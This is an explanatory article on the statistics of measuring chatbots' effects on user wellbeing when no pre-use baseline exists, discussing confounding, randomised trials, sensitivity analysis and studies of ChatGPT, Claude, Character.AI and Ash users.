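# Measuring whether chatbots help or harm their users when no baseline was taken before they started

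## What is being estimated, and what is lost without a baseline?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for practical tasks like writing and looking up information, and some also use them for company or emotional support. People disagree about whether chatbots leave their users better or worse off. The natural way to find out would have been to measure people's wellbeing before they first used a chatbot and again some months later, and to compare the change with that in similar people who had not started. Almost nobody did this, and hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots before anyone began to study their wellbeing systematically.

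A baseline is a record of a person's wellbeing from before they first used a chatbot. A pre-change measurement is taken after they have started using one, but before a particular change such as a model update. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call any opening survey a "baseline survey". Developers can still collect pre-change measurements, but for most users it is too late to take a baseline. How much the missing baseline matters depends on which effect one wants to estimate.

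### Improvement and effect

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city scores 55 on a loneliness questionnaire, where a higher score means more loneliness. She starts using a chatbot, and six months later she scores 50. She may well credit the chatbot. Suppose, though, that she was going to make friends in the city anyway, and that without the chatbot her score would have fallen to 48. Then the chatbot harmed her, because it left her 2 points lonelier than she would otherwise have been, even though her score improved by 5 points while she used it.

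Statisticians describe this situation in terms of potential outcomes. At the six-month mark the woman has two of them, a score of 50 with the chatbot and a score of 48 without it, and the effect of the chatbot on her is the difference between the two. The 48 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person over the same period without the chatbot (or, for other questions, with a different version of it). The 55 is her baseline. Someone could have written down the 55 at the time. Nobody could ever have written down the 48, because it did not happen. A simple sum connects the numbers:

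observed change = effect + change that would have happened anyway

−5 = +2 + (−7)

With a baseline, a researcher can calculate the left-hand side. Splitting it into the two terms on the right also requires an estimate of the counterfactual.

The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate development programmes, calls the before-and-after comparison a "counterfeit" counterfactual and gives an example from rice farming. Farmers harvest 1,000 kilograms per hectare, receive small loans to buy fertiliser, and a year later harvest 1,100. The loans added 100 kilograms only if the harvest would otherwise have stayed at 1,000. If there was a drought in the second year, the harvest would have fallen without the loans, so they added more than 100. If growing conditions improved, they added less. Chatbot users' circumstances also change. Some people probably turn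 to a chatbot at a low point, such as after a break-up or a bereavement, and many of them would have recovered somewhat anyway. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of the chatbot.

Ideally, researchers would compare each user with what the World Bank handbook calls a perfect clone, a copy who is identical except for not using the chatbot. Since no such clones exist, researchers compare groups instead of measuring effects on individuals. They usually estimate the average treatment effect, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as the difference between each person's outcomes with and without the treatment, averaged across everyone who might receive it. The comparison group then has to resemble the users, on average, in everything except chatbot use.

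Suppose chatbot users now average 50 on the loneliness questionnaire and non-users average 48. The 2-point gap would at least suggest an effect if both groups had averaged 55 before any of them started, but not if the users had been 2 points lonelier all along. Without baselines, the data would be the same in both cases. The gap could come from a confounder, a factor such as shyness or unemployment that affects both chatbot use and wellbeing and so makes them move together even if neither causes the other.

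### Why the baselines are missing

Baselines are missing mainly because people take up new technologies before researchers start studying them. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, observes that research on smartphones, video games and social media often began well after they had become part of everyday life. It presents Anthropic's own study as an opportunity to look at AI sooner, but the roughly 2,000 participants were already Claude users. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. The March answers can serve as pre-change measurements for whatever happened to those 624 people over the summer, but not as baselines from before they started using Claude.

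Just under 70 percent of the participants said that life was going well or very well, which Faisal reports is close to the figure for the general public. Without a baseline, this result fits equally well whether Claude users started out happier than average and became less happy, or started out less happy than average and became happier.

A developer's records cannot supply the missing baseline, because they begin with the user's first message. A company can look up what a person typed on their first day, but it has no record of who they were spending time with, or how they felt, in the month before. Even the first day may be too late for a baseline if the person had already used a competitor's chatbot for a year.

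Researchers could in principle still recruit people who have never used a chatbot and take a baseline before introducing them to chatbots. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that such trials can only show effects on new adopters, and that they will become harder to run as the number of non-users shrinks. The remaining non-users are probably also becoming less typical. Someone who has avoided chatbots this long is likely to have reasons for it, and a chatbot may affect that person differently from someone who signed up eagerly in the first year.

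### Four different effects

"The effect of chatbots on wellbeing" is too vague to estimate. An estimand is the exact effect that researchers want to estimate, defined by the population, outcome, period and comparison. For a product that people already use, at least four estimands are worth distinguishing.

| Effect of | Compared with | Is a baseline necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use a chatbot | The same person never starting | Not if researchers assign non-users at random. For people who have already started, nearly always |
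| Continuing to use it | The same user stopping | No, though a pre-change measurement helps |
| Using one model version | The same user having another version | No, though a pre-change measurement helps |
| Losing access | The same user keeping access | No, but without random assignment, pre-change measurements are close to essential |

Only the effect of starting involves a comparison with the time before someone used the chatbot. Unfortunately, most people mean this effect when they ask whether chatbots have been good or bad for their users. For the other three effects, the relevant "before" falls within the period of use, so a developer can plan to measure it.

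The effect of continuing to use a chatbot is closely related to the effect of losing access to it, but the two differ in how the use ends. A person who agrees to stop for two weeks can make other arrangements and knows that the chatbot will come back. When a company shuts down a companion app overnight, its users may lose something they had come to treat as a relationship, and their distress in the following days is part of the effect of losing access.

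Stopping may not undo the effect of starting, so measuring the effect of one may not reveal the effect of the other. The woman in the example above scores 50 for loneliness with the chatbot and would have scored 48 had she never started, so starting made her 2 points lonelier. Suppose she has since let some friendships lapse and would score 53 if she stopped today. Continuing then keeps her 3 points less lonely than stopping would, and a developer who only had data on stopping might conclude that the product had been good for her from the beginning. Deactivation experiments pay randomly chosen existing users to stop for a time, so they mainly provide evidence about continued use. Using them to estimate the effect of starting requires further assumptions.

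### What random assignment can do

If researchers randomly assign people to groups, they can estimate an effect without any earlier measurement. When several thousand people are split at random into two groups, the groups will start with nearly the same average loneliness, shyness, income and everything else, whether or not anybody measured it. Subtracting each group's baseline from its final score would therefore barely change the difference between the groups.

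It has been textbook knowledge for decades that a randomized experiment can work without a baseline. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a standard work, Campbell and Stanley write that "randomization can suffice without the pretest", and complain that researchers use the design too little. They note that almost all agricultural experiments in the tradition of the statistician Ronald Fisher had no pretest. A pretest sometimes makes no sense, for instance when a school introduces an entirely new subject, or when researchers want to know how lawyers' briefs affect a jury's belief in a defendant's guilt. Trochim, in *Two-Group Experimental Designs*, describes two randomly formed groups measured once, at the end, as the simplest experimental design.

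Campbell and Stanley give three reasons why an earlier measurement is still useful in a trial. It makes the statistical test more powerful, lets researchers see whether the effect differs between people who began with high and low scores, and helps them check for differential attrition, which is dropout at different rates in the groups being compared. If the loneliest people leave one group and stay in the other, the remaining groups are no longer alike, and researchers may be able to see this in the earlier scores. A measurement from the week before the trial is enough for all three purposes, so a developer that randomises among existing users and surveys them first loses very little by not having measured them before they started using the chatbot. However, the trial cannot estimate how starting to use the chatbot affected those users years earlier.

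Another limit is unrelated to baselines. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that a researcher can assign a person to a chatbot but cannot assign a conversation, because the person helps to write it. In their example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so their conversations differ greatly because of traits that probably also affect the outcome. Random assignment identifies the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, whether or not people complied with the assignment. It does not by itself identify the effect of an uncivil conversation.

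The same holds for a developer that randomly gives half its users a warmer model. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of deploying that model. If the developer instead groups users by how warm their conversations turned out, it is comparing different kinds of people, even though the data come from a randomised trial. This matters little for deciding which model to release, because that decision depends on the effect of deployment. It matters more to anyone who wants to know why the warmer model had that effect.

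### What chatbot use replaces

Even with perfect data, an effect has a size and a sign only relative to some alternative. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that researchers know this, but that they and others often overlook it when interpreting studies of chatbots. One of his examples is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. The participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, those with access to Therabot had improved significantly compared with a waiting-list control group.

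Critics objected to comparing Therabot with a waiting list. There is some evidence that being on a waiting list makes symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know that treatment exists but not be getting it. Therabot might have looked less impressive against a human therapist, a support group or a digital therapy without AI. The trial did not compare it with human therapy, yet the university's press release and the media coverage leaned towards the idea that it rivalled human therapy. Tappin does not conclude that the waiting list was the wrong choice, since therapists are scarce and for some people the real alternative is months of waiting. Outside the clinic, there are even more alternatives to compare a chatbot with. In loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a chatbot did better than watching YouTube but about as well as talking to a stranger online.

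A chatbot's average effect also depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose an hour with a chatbot lowers loneliness by 2 points for people who would otherwise have watched videos and raises it by 4 points for people who would otherwise have called a friend. If 80 percent of users would have watched videos, the chatbot lowers average loneliness by 0.8 points. If 60 percent would have, it raises average loneliness by 0.4 points, even though the chatbot and its effect on each group are the same.

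Tappin holds that no counterfactual is correct in itself, but that the right one for measuring the effect on individuals and society is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. This seems right, but it is hard to apply because there is little reliable evidence on what chatbot use replaces. Widespread adoption can also change the alternatives. A friend whom a user would once have called may now be busy with their own chatbot, and a trial that takes the chatbot away from one user does not make that friend available again. A developer choosing between two model versions has an easier task, because the alternative to one version is the other and the developer controls both.

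The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to a harmful decision they would not otherwise have taken. As far as Tappin could establish, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means using no AI, a different version of the same AI or some other source of information.

### Wellbeing scales and sample sizes

Wellbeing has several parts, so an estimand has to name the outcome. Zhao and colleagues used four main kinds of measure. For loneliness, they drew on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose full version has twenty items and gives totals between 20 and 80. They also used questions about recent emotional state, an inventory of thriving that covers broader subjective wellbeing, and scales of psychological needs, which measure whether people feel competent, free to make their own choices and connected to others. Anthropic asked about life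 satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

The MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users that measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. The starting point for the last two is known without a survey, because a person who has never used a chatbot cannot depend on one or use it problematically. But these outcomes don't measure wellbeing as such, and a person could become more dependent on a chatbot and less lonely at the same time.

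To compare results across scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points, the 2-point harm in the example is an effect of 0.2 SD.

The size of the effect determines how many people a trial needs. In SD units, the difference between the averages of two groups of *n* people has a standard error of √(2/*n*), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Researchers conventionally want an 80 percent probability of detecting an effect that exists (80% power) and accept a 5 percent probability of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). For that, the true effect *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² / *d*², or roughly:

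people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

| Effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the sample it needs. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3 SD and expected to lose a fifth of their participants. By the rule, they needed about 445 recruits, and they enrolled 625. An effect of 0.05 SD would be too small for a trial of that size to detect reliably, although across hundreds of millions of users it could add up to a good deal of harm or benefit. A developer can assign far larger groups, provided enough people in them answer its surveys.

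If a pre-change score has a correlation of *r* with the final score, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample by about 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.2 SD falls from 400 people per group to about 204. This formula accounts only for chance error. In a comparison without random assignment, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce confounding.

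## Why is it not enough to compare heavy users with light users?

A developer without baselines still knows how much each person uses its chatbot. It can send a single survey, split the respondents into heavy and light users, and compare their average loneliness. Such a study is cheap and can be very large, but it can show a big difference even when the chatbot has no effect.

Suppose 1,000 people score 60 on the loneliness questionnaire and another 1,000 score 40. Lonelier people have more empty evenings, so 60 percent of the first group use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20 percent of the second. Suppose also that using the chatbot changes nobody's score.

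| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 60 | 600 | 400 |
| People who score 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Average score | 55 | 46.7 |

The heavy users average 55 because three quarters of them come from the lonelier group. The SD in this population is 10 points, so the gap of 8.3 points is 0.83 SD, which would be a very large effect if heavy use had caused it. If heavy use instead lowered loneliness by 5 points, the heavy users would average 50, which is still higher than the light users' average, so a helpful chatbot would look harmful.

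In this example, loneliness leads to chatbot use, but a worried reader would infer from the averages that chatbot use leads to loneliness. This mistake is called reverse causation. A confounder, which is something that affects both chatbot use and loneliness, could produce the same table. For instance, many of the heavy users may have lost their jobs, which made them lonelier and gave them more time to chat. Whether loneliness is a case of reverse causation or a confounder depends partly on when it is measured. Last year's loneliness may affect both how much a person uses a chatbot now and how lonely they are now, which would make it a confounder.

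With baselines, a researcher could compare heavy and light users who both began at 60, and would find no difference. Rougher information removes only part of the gap. Suppose the researcher has only a yes-or-no question about past loneliness, and one in five people in each group answer it wrongly. Among those who answer yes, heavy users average 58.5 and light users 53.3. Among those who answer no, the averages are 48.6 and 42.2. Adjusting for the answer shrinks the gap from 8.3 points to about 5.7, although the true effect is zero. Statisticians call the remainder residual confounding, and it is a problem for nearly every study that "controls for" loneliness with a short questionnaire.

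### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The four-week ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier includes both a randomised comparison and a comparison of heavy with light users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of interacting with ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot and largely decided for themselves how much to use it.

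The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness or the other three outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people.

Only the comparison between conditions supports a causal conclusion. Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so those who got the engaging voice were otherwise much like those who got text. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and been lonelier at the end of the month. Researchers could not use a first-day survey to adjust for this, because the break-up had not happened yet. According to the MIT Media Lab summary of the trial, the design cannot establish causation for personal factors, including how long people used the chatbot. In MIT Media Lab's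 *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news article about the results, Fang says the researchers are wary of people concluding that heavier use is necessarily bad.

The MIT Media Lab summary also reports that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence at moderate usage. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same weakness as grouping users by how warm their conversations turned out to be.

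It is also easy to read too much into the lack of significant effects. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using it and could not show whether people would have been better off without it. Each way of interacting had about 327 participants. By the sample-size rule given earlier, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for the opening survey, but could easily miss a smaller one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, did include people without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

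### Character.AI users, a year apart

On Character.AI, people talk to characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. In a single survey of 1,131 users, those who used it for companionship had lower wellbeing. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the research, gives a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and naming companionship as the main reason for using the platform. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship there, so some of this difference was probably present before they started using it.

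The share of survey respondents who count as companionship users also depends heavily on the definition. Only 12 percent named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51 percent described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Among those who shared their chat logs, 93 percent had at least one companion-like conversation.

Surveying the same people again should help. If earlier use predicts later wellbeing, reverse causation becomes a less likely explanation. Researchers can also adjust for how each person was doing in the first survey, which reduces the influence of lasting traits such as shyness. Neither method accounts for changes between the surveys, such as a divorce or a new job.

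In *Living with AI Companions*, a second study of Character.AI users by much the same team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far the chatbot had become part of each person's daily life, how much the person used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it. None of these measures from the first survey directly predicted wellbeing in the second. After adjustment for earlier wellbeing and later engagement, the coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

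Zhang and colleagues did find significant indirect associations, of −0.02 to −0.03 SD. People who were more engaged in the first survey tended to be more engaged in the second, and those who were more engaged in the second tended to have lower wellbeing in that same survey. Because the second step compares engagement and wellbeing at the same point in time, reverse causation is again possible. Users who drifted away from friends during the year, and turned to Character.AI because of it, would produce the same pattern.

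The team's favoured explanation, that chatbots displace time with other people, has a similar problem. In the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with others in person, and in-person contact was associated with higher wellbeing. But the first survey did not measure contact, so the data cannot show whether the chatbot use or the lack of company came first.

The first survey was not a baseline either, because half the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when they answered it. If the platform had harmed them in their first few months, that harm would already have lowered their first wellbeing score, and adjusting for that score would have hidden it.

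The study lost 62.9 percent of its participants before the second survey. Most of them had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited, which is less worrying than if they had left because of how they felt about the chatbot. But the second survey still under-represents happy users and heavy users. The odds of returning were about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation of extra wellbeing, and about 37 percent lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use.

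Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that chance to the equations for wellbeing. They acknowledge that the correction cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe. They also had no information about changes that Character.AI made to its models and moderation during the study.

Average agreement with the statement "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, about a third of a standard deviation. This doesn't show that the platform harmed users, because the study had no comparison group of similar non-users over the same year. Some of the fall may also be due to unhappier users being more likely to return.

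### A panel that included non-users

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for twelve months, whether or not they used chatbots socially. The study asked participants in each of four waves how often they had used chatbots over the past four months for things like advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or companionship. Only 26 to 30 percent reported any such use in a given wave. For participants who began during the study, the answers they gave before starting are close to a baseline, at least for social use.

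Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one wave tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated in the next wave. They measured isolation with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

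The disagreement between the two measures matters because only one suggests harm. It could be real, since a person might start to feel isolated within months while their wider social life takes longer to change. But residual confounding would produce the same pattern. Answers to a single question are noisy, so a person who gives an unusually low answer one month will often give a more ordinary one the next (regression to the mean). Adjusting for one such answer leaves part of the person's real isolation unaccounted for, as with the yes-or-no question in the example above. If that remaining isolation persists and also leads to more chatbot use, chatbot use will predict later isolation without causing any of it. A better measure of isolation would then shrink the apparent effect.

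Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that these events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Smaller changes that a list of life events would miss, such as a spell of low mood or a slowly fading friendship, could still explain it.

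Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, 466 answered three, and about a third answered two or fewer. All the measures were self-reports, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Their evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots seems the firmer of the two findings, since it appeared with both measures. It also gives more reason to distrust simple comparisons of heavy and light users.

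### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic matched people's survey answers with its own records of their Claude use, so it did not have to rely on their memories of how much they had used it. Active minutes, active days and the number of conversations had no clear relationship with wellbeing. But 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a measure called intentionality, which is how deliberately people use AI and whether they can control their use. People with higher intentionality tended to score better on all four wellbeing measures. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36.

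These findings don't show that the amount of use does no harm or that deliberate use does people good. Confounding can hide an effect as easily as it can create one. In the example at the start of this section, if heavy use lowered loneliness by 8.3 points, heavy and light users would have the same average and the chatbot would seem to do nothing. People who are generally content and in control of their lives probably also use AI deliberately, as they do their phones and money. To find out whether deliberate use helps, a developer would have to encourage it in a randomly chosen group of users.

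The follow-up survey in September instead showed how the same people had changed. Average perceived capability fell from 4.21 in March to 4.12, the only statistically significant fall among the four measures. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times the average. A quarter of them said some of their skills had deteriorated, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 and over. But most people who discussed their skills in interviews said they had improved a skill or gained one.

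Everyone in the study used Claude, so there is no comparison group to show how capability would have changed without it. Relying on Claude may make people feel less capable, and the reports of lost skills offer some support for this, but there are other possible explanations. AI models improved a great deal between March and September, and someone who had not used one all summer might still have felt less capable after reading about them. Many people in their early twenties also finish their studies over the summer and start looking for work, which could explain why their scores fell furthest.

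Chance is another possible explanation. With four independent measures and a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Dropout could also have skewed the results, since only 28 percent of the March participants answered again in September. If people who felt that Claude was eroding their skills were more eager to talk about it, they would be over-represented among those who answered both times.

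### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can never list every possible confounder, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would need to be to account for a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. One popular version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It starts from a risk ratio (RR), which is how many times more common an outcome is in one group than in another:

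E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A difference of *d* SD corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly e^(0.91*d*). In the example, the gap after adjustment for the yes-or-no question was 5.7 points, or 0.57 SD, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.68 and an E-value of about 2.7. To explain away the whole gap, a hidden confounder would have to be related to both heavy use and loneliness by risk ratios of about 2.7 each, beyond what the question captured. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

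The gap in the example is entirely spurious, because a hidden confounder, how lonely people really were, completely determines their scores. A reader who thought such a confounder unlikely could wrongly conclude that the chatbot probably does harm. An E-value is only as informative as the reader's knowledge of which confounders might exist, and when the outcome is loneliness, earlier loneliness is always an obvious and powerful candidate.

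The calculation is even less reassuring for the chatbot studies. The largest indirect association that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.03 SD, has an E-value of about 1.2. A bout of depression or the loss of a job could easily be related that strongly to both chatbot use and wellbeing. Their results held up when they simulated a range of unobserved changes in chatbot use between the two surveys, but those simulations don't test for a hidden cause of both use and wellbeing.

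The economist Emily Oster's method uses the measured confounders as a guide to the unmeasured ones. A researcher estimates the gap between heavy and light users with and without adjusting for the measured confounders, and notes how much adjustment raises R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. If R² rises a lot and the gap barely moves, other confounders probably would not move it much either. If the gap shrinks quickly as R² rises, unmeasured confounders are a greater concern. The method produces a number, δ, that measures how strongly the unmeasured confounders would have to be related to chatbot use, relative to the measured ones, for the true effect to be zero. Researchers often treat a δ above 1 as a sign that a finding is robust.

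The answer depends heavily on an assumption about how much of the outcome a complete set of confounders could explain. In the example, adjustment reduces the gap from 8.3 points to 5.7 and raises R² from 0.17 to 0.43. Oster suggests assuming that the complete model would have an R² 1.3 times the adjusted one, which is 0.56 here. Her standard approximation then gives a δ of about 4.4, which makes the spurious gap look very robust. But a complete model of this invented population would explain all of the outcome, so the correct R² is 1 and δ is exactly 1. Hidden confounding only as strong as the measured kind would therefore be enough to produce the gap. Real surveys never reach an R² of 1, because answers are partly random, but nobody knows the right figure for wellbeing among chatbot users.

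### Outcomes that a chatbot cannot have affected

Sensitivity analysis shows how much confounding a result could withstand, but not whether any is present. To detect it, researchers can check a negative-control outcome, which the suspected confounders would affect but the product could not. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one in a 2006 study of flu vaccines in older people. Vaccinated people were much less likely to die than unvaccinated people both in winter and before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them from flu. They were healthier to begin with, so the vaccine could not be credited with the whole difference in winter deaths.

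A developer could do something similar by asking users whether they had treatment for depression before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Suppose 30 percent of the lonelier people in the example had such treatment, and 10 percent of the others. Then 25 percent of heavy users would say yes, compared with about 17 percent of light users. ChatGPT cannot have caused a difference that predates its release, so the developer would know that its heavy and light users differed from the start.

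Finding no difference in past depression between heavy and light users would be weaker evidence, because the groups could still differ in something the question misses, such as recent unemployment. The control has to share the confounders that matter for the main outcome, and researchers have to argue that it does from what they know about users' lives. In a panel like Folk and Dunn's, isolation in the first wave is a good candidate and needs no extra question. Some participants reported no social chatbot use in that wave and took it up later. If they were already more isolated then than the people who never took it up, their later use cannot be the reason.

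## Can a baseline be rebuilt from records made before people used a chatbot?

Before they started using chatbots, many people had left some record of how they were doing by posting on social media, answering yearly surveys run for other purposes, or seeing a doctor. To use such a record as a baseline, a researcher also has to know when the person first used a chatbot, and few sources contain both the record and that date. For example, a doctor's notes from 2021 may describe a patient's depression in detail, but they cannot show whether the patient later started using ChatGPT.

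### Panels, browsing histories and health records

Long-running population panels put the same questions to the same people every year or so. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked about life satisfaction since the 1980s and more recently added questions about AI at work. IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used the panel to compare workers in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Life satisfaction in the two groups diverged after AI adoption picked up in 2015, with the more exposed workers reporting lower levels.

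That study concerns workplace AI, not chatbots, but the same approach would work for chatbots if panels asked their members when they first used one, not just whether they use one now. Without that date, researchers can't tell which of a person's earlier answers are baselines. The panel studies of chatbots published in 2025 and 2026 mostly recruited their own participants, long after ChatGPT came out.

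Browsing histories show when people started using a chatbot. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses American households' web browsing records from 2021 onwards, which begin the year before ChatGPT's release. Households may take up ChatGPT because of a life event such as a new job, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used each household's 2021 browsing to estimate how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to it, and used that estimate to isolate the part of adoption that did not depend on later events. They estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times its previous level (150 log points). This assumes that households with different habits in 2021 would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. The baseline also measures only behaviour, and more leisure browsing could mean that people had more free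 time or that they were seeing less of their friends.

Health records contain dated diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, but they rarely mention chatbots. Futurism reports that psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says in the university's announcement, *New research*, that the search could only find cases staff had written down, and that part of the rise in recorded cases probably reflects growing awareness among staff. Patients without such a note can't be treated as a comparison group of non-users, because many of them probably use chatbots too. It would be better to ask a large sample of people when they started using chatbots and, with their consent, link their answers to their earlier records.

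### Asking people to remember

The easiest way to rebuild a baseline is to ask users how lonely they were before they started. But people tend to reconstruct their past feelings from how they feel now and what they believe has changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this in 1984 using a study-skills course. They randomly assigned students to the course or a waiting list, and later asked them to recall how they had first rated their skills. Those who had taken the course remembered their earlier ratings as lower than they were. They thought they had improved, although the course did not raise their grades.

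Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake. If the woman who scored 55 for loneliness before she started and 50 six months later believes her chatbot helped, she may recall a score of 60, which doubles her apparent improvement. A user who has read that chatbots make people lonely may instead remember being less lonely at the start than they were.

Response shift, a change in how a person uses a scale, also affects recall. Someone who has spent months discussing their feelings with a chatbot may come to think that they used to be lonelier than they realised. They might now give a 7 to a degree of loneliness they once called a 5, so their score could rise even if they felt the same. Researchers sometimes address this with a "then-test", which asks people at the end of a study to rate both their present and their past on the scale as they now understand it. But a then-test depends entirely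 on memory, and if it disagrees with the original score, researchers can't easily tell whether the person's use of the scale or their memory has changed.

People are more likely to remember facts correctly, such as whether they lived alone or were seeing a therapist in the month before they signed up, than how lonely they felt. A developer could also measure how accurately people recall their answers by surveying new users today and asking them in six months what they said. That would give a rough correction for people who signed up earlier, although they have to remember further back.

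### People who sign up when they feel worst

Even an accurate baseline has to be compared with something. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 people who began using Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, between January and June 2026. Two of its four authors work for the company. The app offered a short questionnaire at the end of the first session and another four weeks later. The first scores are not true baselines, because people had already talked to Ash, but they come close for outcomes such as sleep over the past week.

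| | Start | Week 4 | Change (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |

All four improvements were statistically significant, but there was no control group. People often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many of them would have felt better a month later anyway. This effect, regression to the mean, occurs whenever people enter a study because of an extreme score on a measure that varies over time.

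The study contains enough information for a rough estimate of its size. If people sign up because of how they feel at the time, the expected change is

(1 − *r*) × (usual average − average at sign-up)

where *r* is the correlation between the first and second scores. For life satisfaction, the opening scores explained 28.1 percent of the variation at week 4, so *r* is about 0.53. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite an international average of 6.7 for life satisfaction. If Ash users were ordinary people having a bad month, their average would have risen by 0.47 × 1.74, or about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.5 points they gained. They are probably less satisfied than average even in a normal month, which would make the expected rise smaller. But a usual average of 6.0 would be enough to account for the whole improvement. If instead they were always at about 5 and signed up at no particular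 time, regression to the mean would explain none of it.

Because of concerns that chatbots inflate users' opinions of themselves, the questionnaire also asked whether people thought they had special abilities that others lack. The average barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. This is reassuring about that harm. It is also what we would expect from regression to the mean, since people don't usually seek mental health support because they have an unusually high or low opinion of their abilities.

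An earlier study of Ash is even more vulnerable to this problem because it selected people for their symptoms. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, their depression had fallen by 0.93 SD, but this study had no control group either. Some people reach the cutoff for moderate symptoms only because they are having a bad week, and their scores will tend to fall when they answer again.

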